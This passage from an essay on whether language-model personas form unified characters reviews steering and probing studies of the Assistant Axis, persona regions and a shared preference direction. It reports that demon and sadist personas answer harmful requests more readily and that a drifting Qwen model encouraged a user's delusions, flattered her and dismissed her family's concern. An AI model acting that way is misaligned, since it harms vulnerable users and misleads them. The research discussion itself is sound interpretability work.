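So the roles differ mainly along a few dimensions, which gives holism some support. If four numbers completely determined Gemma's character, one could set at most four traits freely, and all the others would follow. But the other 30 per cent of the variance is spread over hundreds of smaller components, and a small component may still strongly affect behaviour. Lu and colleagues found that the components explained only 19.4 to 33.6 per cent of the variation in activations in ordinary conversations. Much of the rest presumably comes from topic and wording.

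The method also suits broad traits better than narrow ones. Each point averages over answers to as many as 240 questions, which obscures anything a character does in only a few situations. If a model's pirate were brave only at sea, as Doris might expect, the average would not show it.

The largest component was much the same in all three models. It ran from roles such as *bard* and *ghost* to roles such as *evaluator* and *consultant*, and the models' default assistant was close to the *evaluator* end. On the other leading components, the default was nearer the middle. Lu and colleagues therefore computed an "Assistant Axis" by subtracting the average of the fully performed roles from the default assistant's average.

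Steering along this axis changed several traits at once. When prompted to act as a debugger, unsteered Qwen 3 32B gave its name as Qwen and described itself as a language model. Steered away from the assistant, it called itself Alex Carter, a developer with over ten years' experience. Steered further, it wrote a prayer to "the god of the code". Steering Gemma's pre-trained version towards the assistant made its self-descriptions more agreeable, less outgoing and less anxious. The same steering made the self-descriptions of Llama 3.1's pre-trained version more agreeable and less open to new ideas.

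However, moving a model along one axis away from its default character makes other characters available without determining which one appears. The *angel* and *demon* roles are about equally far from the assistant, but a model playing the demon was more likely to answer harmful requests. Across the roles, distance from the assistant correlated only moderately with harmful answers (0.39 to 0.52).

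### How well the structure of personas is established

Beckmann and Butlin divide the evidence about personas among three hypotheses. In their view, the best supported is that persona vectors are gateways, each opening a wide range of behaviour in almost any context. The spread of misalignment from narrow training is strong evidence for this. But Big Five vectors depend on context, which is a reason for caution, because evil may have a gateway even if some other traits do not.

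Another hypothesis is that these vectors form a space with few dimensions. Beckmann and Butlin call the evidence promising but limited, since it comes from one study of three open models. Lu and colleagues repeated their analysis with 240 traits in place of roles and again found few dimensions. They also found nearly the same components in Gemma's pre-trained version, with cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 for the largest three. But they fed that version the finished assistant's answers instead of having it write its own, so part of the similarity may come from the shared text.

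The remaining hypothesis is that the space contains distinct regions, each corresponding to one persona. A model should tend to enter such a region and stay there. Beckmann and Butlin find partial evidence for three such regions. One is the usual assistant. Another is the evil persona, which models reach through different kinds of training. It is hard to remove once a conversation has brought it out. The third is "Aura", Chalmers's name for the apparently conscious being that some users believe they have discovered in a model.

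Some of Lu and colleagues' measurements fit this hypothesis poorly. They simulated long conversations and found that the latest user message explained 53 to 77 per cent of the variance in where the next reply fell on the axis. If regions held models in place strongly, the previous position should have mattered more. But a Qwen model prompted to act as a dealer in inside information drifted back towards the assistant after a few ordinary requests for explanations, as expected if the assistant's region attracts models.

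The model-persona view depends on whether the regions that personas occupy have edges, and nobody has yet shown that they do. Researchers could test this by steering a model in small, equal steps. Many traits should hold steady for several steps and then change together if the regions are separate, but change gradually if personas blend into one another.

### One direction of liking for many characters

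Two personas that want opposite things might still use the same internal machinery for wanting. Gilg and colleagues tested this by offering models pairs of tasks and recording which they chose. From thousands of choices, they gave each task a utility, a number that is higher the more often the task wins. They then fitted a linear probe, which is a direction w and a constant b chosen so that

predicted utility = w · activation + b

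comes as close as possible to the measured utilities. On new tasks, the predictions correlated with the real utilities at 0.87 in Gemma-3-27B and 0.94 in Qwen-3.5-122B.

Gilg and colleagues fitted the probe only to the default assistant, then used it on prompted personas, including Damien Kross, who enjoys cruelty for its own sake. His utilities correlated with the assistant's at −0.15, so a probe that had learned only the assistant's tastes should have failed with him. Instead, its predictions correlated weakly but positively with his utilities, at +0.24. They repeated the comparison for all 42 ways of training on one of seven personas and testing on another, and the probe always did better than the similarity between the two personas' tastes would predict.

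Gemma also processed completed answers to harmful and harmless versions of the same requests. Harmful answers scored 4.52 lower on the probe than harmless ones under the assistant persona, but 1.15 higher under Kross. A similar probe built on a separate model that only encodes text still scored the harmful answers lower. So the direction in Gemma seems to track what the current persona likes, not just what the text is about.

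Steering experiments support this. The researchers added the direction to the words of one task and subtracted it from the words of the other. As they moved from steering strongly against a task to steering strongly towards it, the assistant's chance of choosing it rose from about 1 to 99 per cent. For six other personas, it rose on average from about 5 to 95 per cent. Adding the direction during open-ended conversation made Kross more evil and a contrarian persona more contrarian, but didn't make the assistant measurably more evil.

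Opponents of holism can cite these results as evidence that a single part can serve many characters. Holists can respond that the part's effect depends on the rest of the character. Adding the same numbers intensifies cruelty in Kross but not in the assistant, so nobody could label the direction "cruel" or "kind" without knowing the character.

The sharing may not extend to every persona. When Gilg and colleagues trained Qwen-3.5-122B to be a sadist, the assistant's probe predicted the sadist's preferences at −0.10, and the sadist's probe predicted the assistant's at +0.05. The probe did transfer to eleven fine-tuned characters in a smaller Llama model, so training a character into the weights doesn't always prevent sharing. Steering also failed to control choices in Qwen, and the researchers suggest that larger models may have room to keep their personas' preferences more separate.

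### One control, many traits

These experiments suggest that researchers can adjust individual controls in a language model, but that adjusting one tends to shift many traits together, often into a pattern that people recognise as a character. Neither side originally held this position.

Dennett's surgery could therefore have another outcome. Asked for the brother's name, Tom might invent one, along with an address and a family quarrel. Alex Carter's career was invented in a similar way, when the researchers added one direction and the model supplied a name and work history to go with it. This fits Davidson's view that a belief needs others around it, but it means that nobody has to install them individually. Alex Carter may still be only a passing performance. That depends on whether the model gives the same details when asked again, which Lu and colleagues' selected answers don't show.

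A holist could reply that holism predicts that a control will bring a whole character with it. That is a fair point about traits depending on one another, but it doesn't support the unity of the virtues. Aristotle thought that wisdom held the virtues together, whereas a villain's traits occur together in a model without any wisdom. The more likely cause is pre-training text, where writers often give the same character greed, cruelty and a taste for domination. The traits may then be united only by what authors and readers expect of that type of character.

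Circumstances easily change a model's behavior, which gives situationists some support. In Lu and colleagues' simulations, models stayed close to the assistant persona when conversations concerned coding or writing, and drifted away from it when a user was distressed or asked about the model's own nature. But the drift affected more than one narrow response. In one conversation, Qwen encouraged a user's delusions, flattered her and dismissed her family's concern. So the situation seems to determine which character the model takes on, and that character then shapes many responses. This is closer to Badhwar's limited unity than to Doris's fragments, because good traits occur together in one kind of conversation and fail in another.

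Researchers can measure and change broad traits in models, as trait psychologists would argue, but the Big Five may be the wrong dimensions to adjust. They summarise how people differ from one another, while the largest difference Lu and colleagues found was how far a model had moved from its trained default, which has no obvious equivalent in people.

### What would count against it

This position predicts that traits form blocks that rise and fall together, whichever trait in the block is steered. Researchers could test this by steering each of Zeng and colleagues' 53 traits in turn and scoring all 53 each time, which would give 2,809 results. If only the steered trait changed each time, along with its opposites and near-synonyms, the traits would be independent and the position would be wrong. It would also be wrong if the other traits changed in unrelated ways from one set of questions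 to the next, since a shift without a stable pattern is damage rather than a character.

The directions for Hunter and colleagues' 24 traits shared one axis, which gives some support to that prediction. But the shared axis might also reflect something less interesting, such as longer or less guarded answers.

The scoring is another weak point. People who form a good impression of someone on one quality tend to rate that person highly on others, and a judge model may do the same. If it scores a rude answer as careless and unimaginative too, three traits will seem to have changed when only one has. Researchers could guard against this by measuring some traits without a judge. For example, they could measure carefulness by counting mistakes in a long calculation, and honesty by whether the model accurately reports a score it could exaggerate without being caught. If steering for rudeness changed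 the judge's ratings but not these results, much of the apparent link between the traits would come from the judge.
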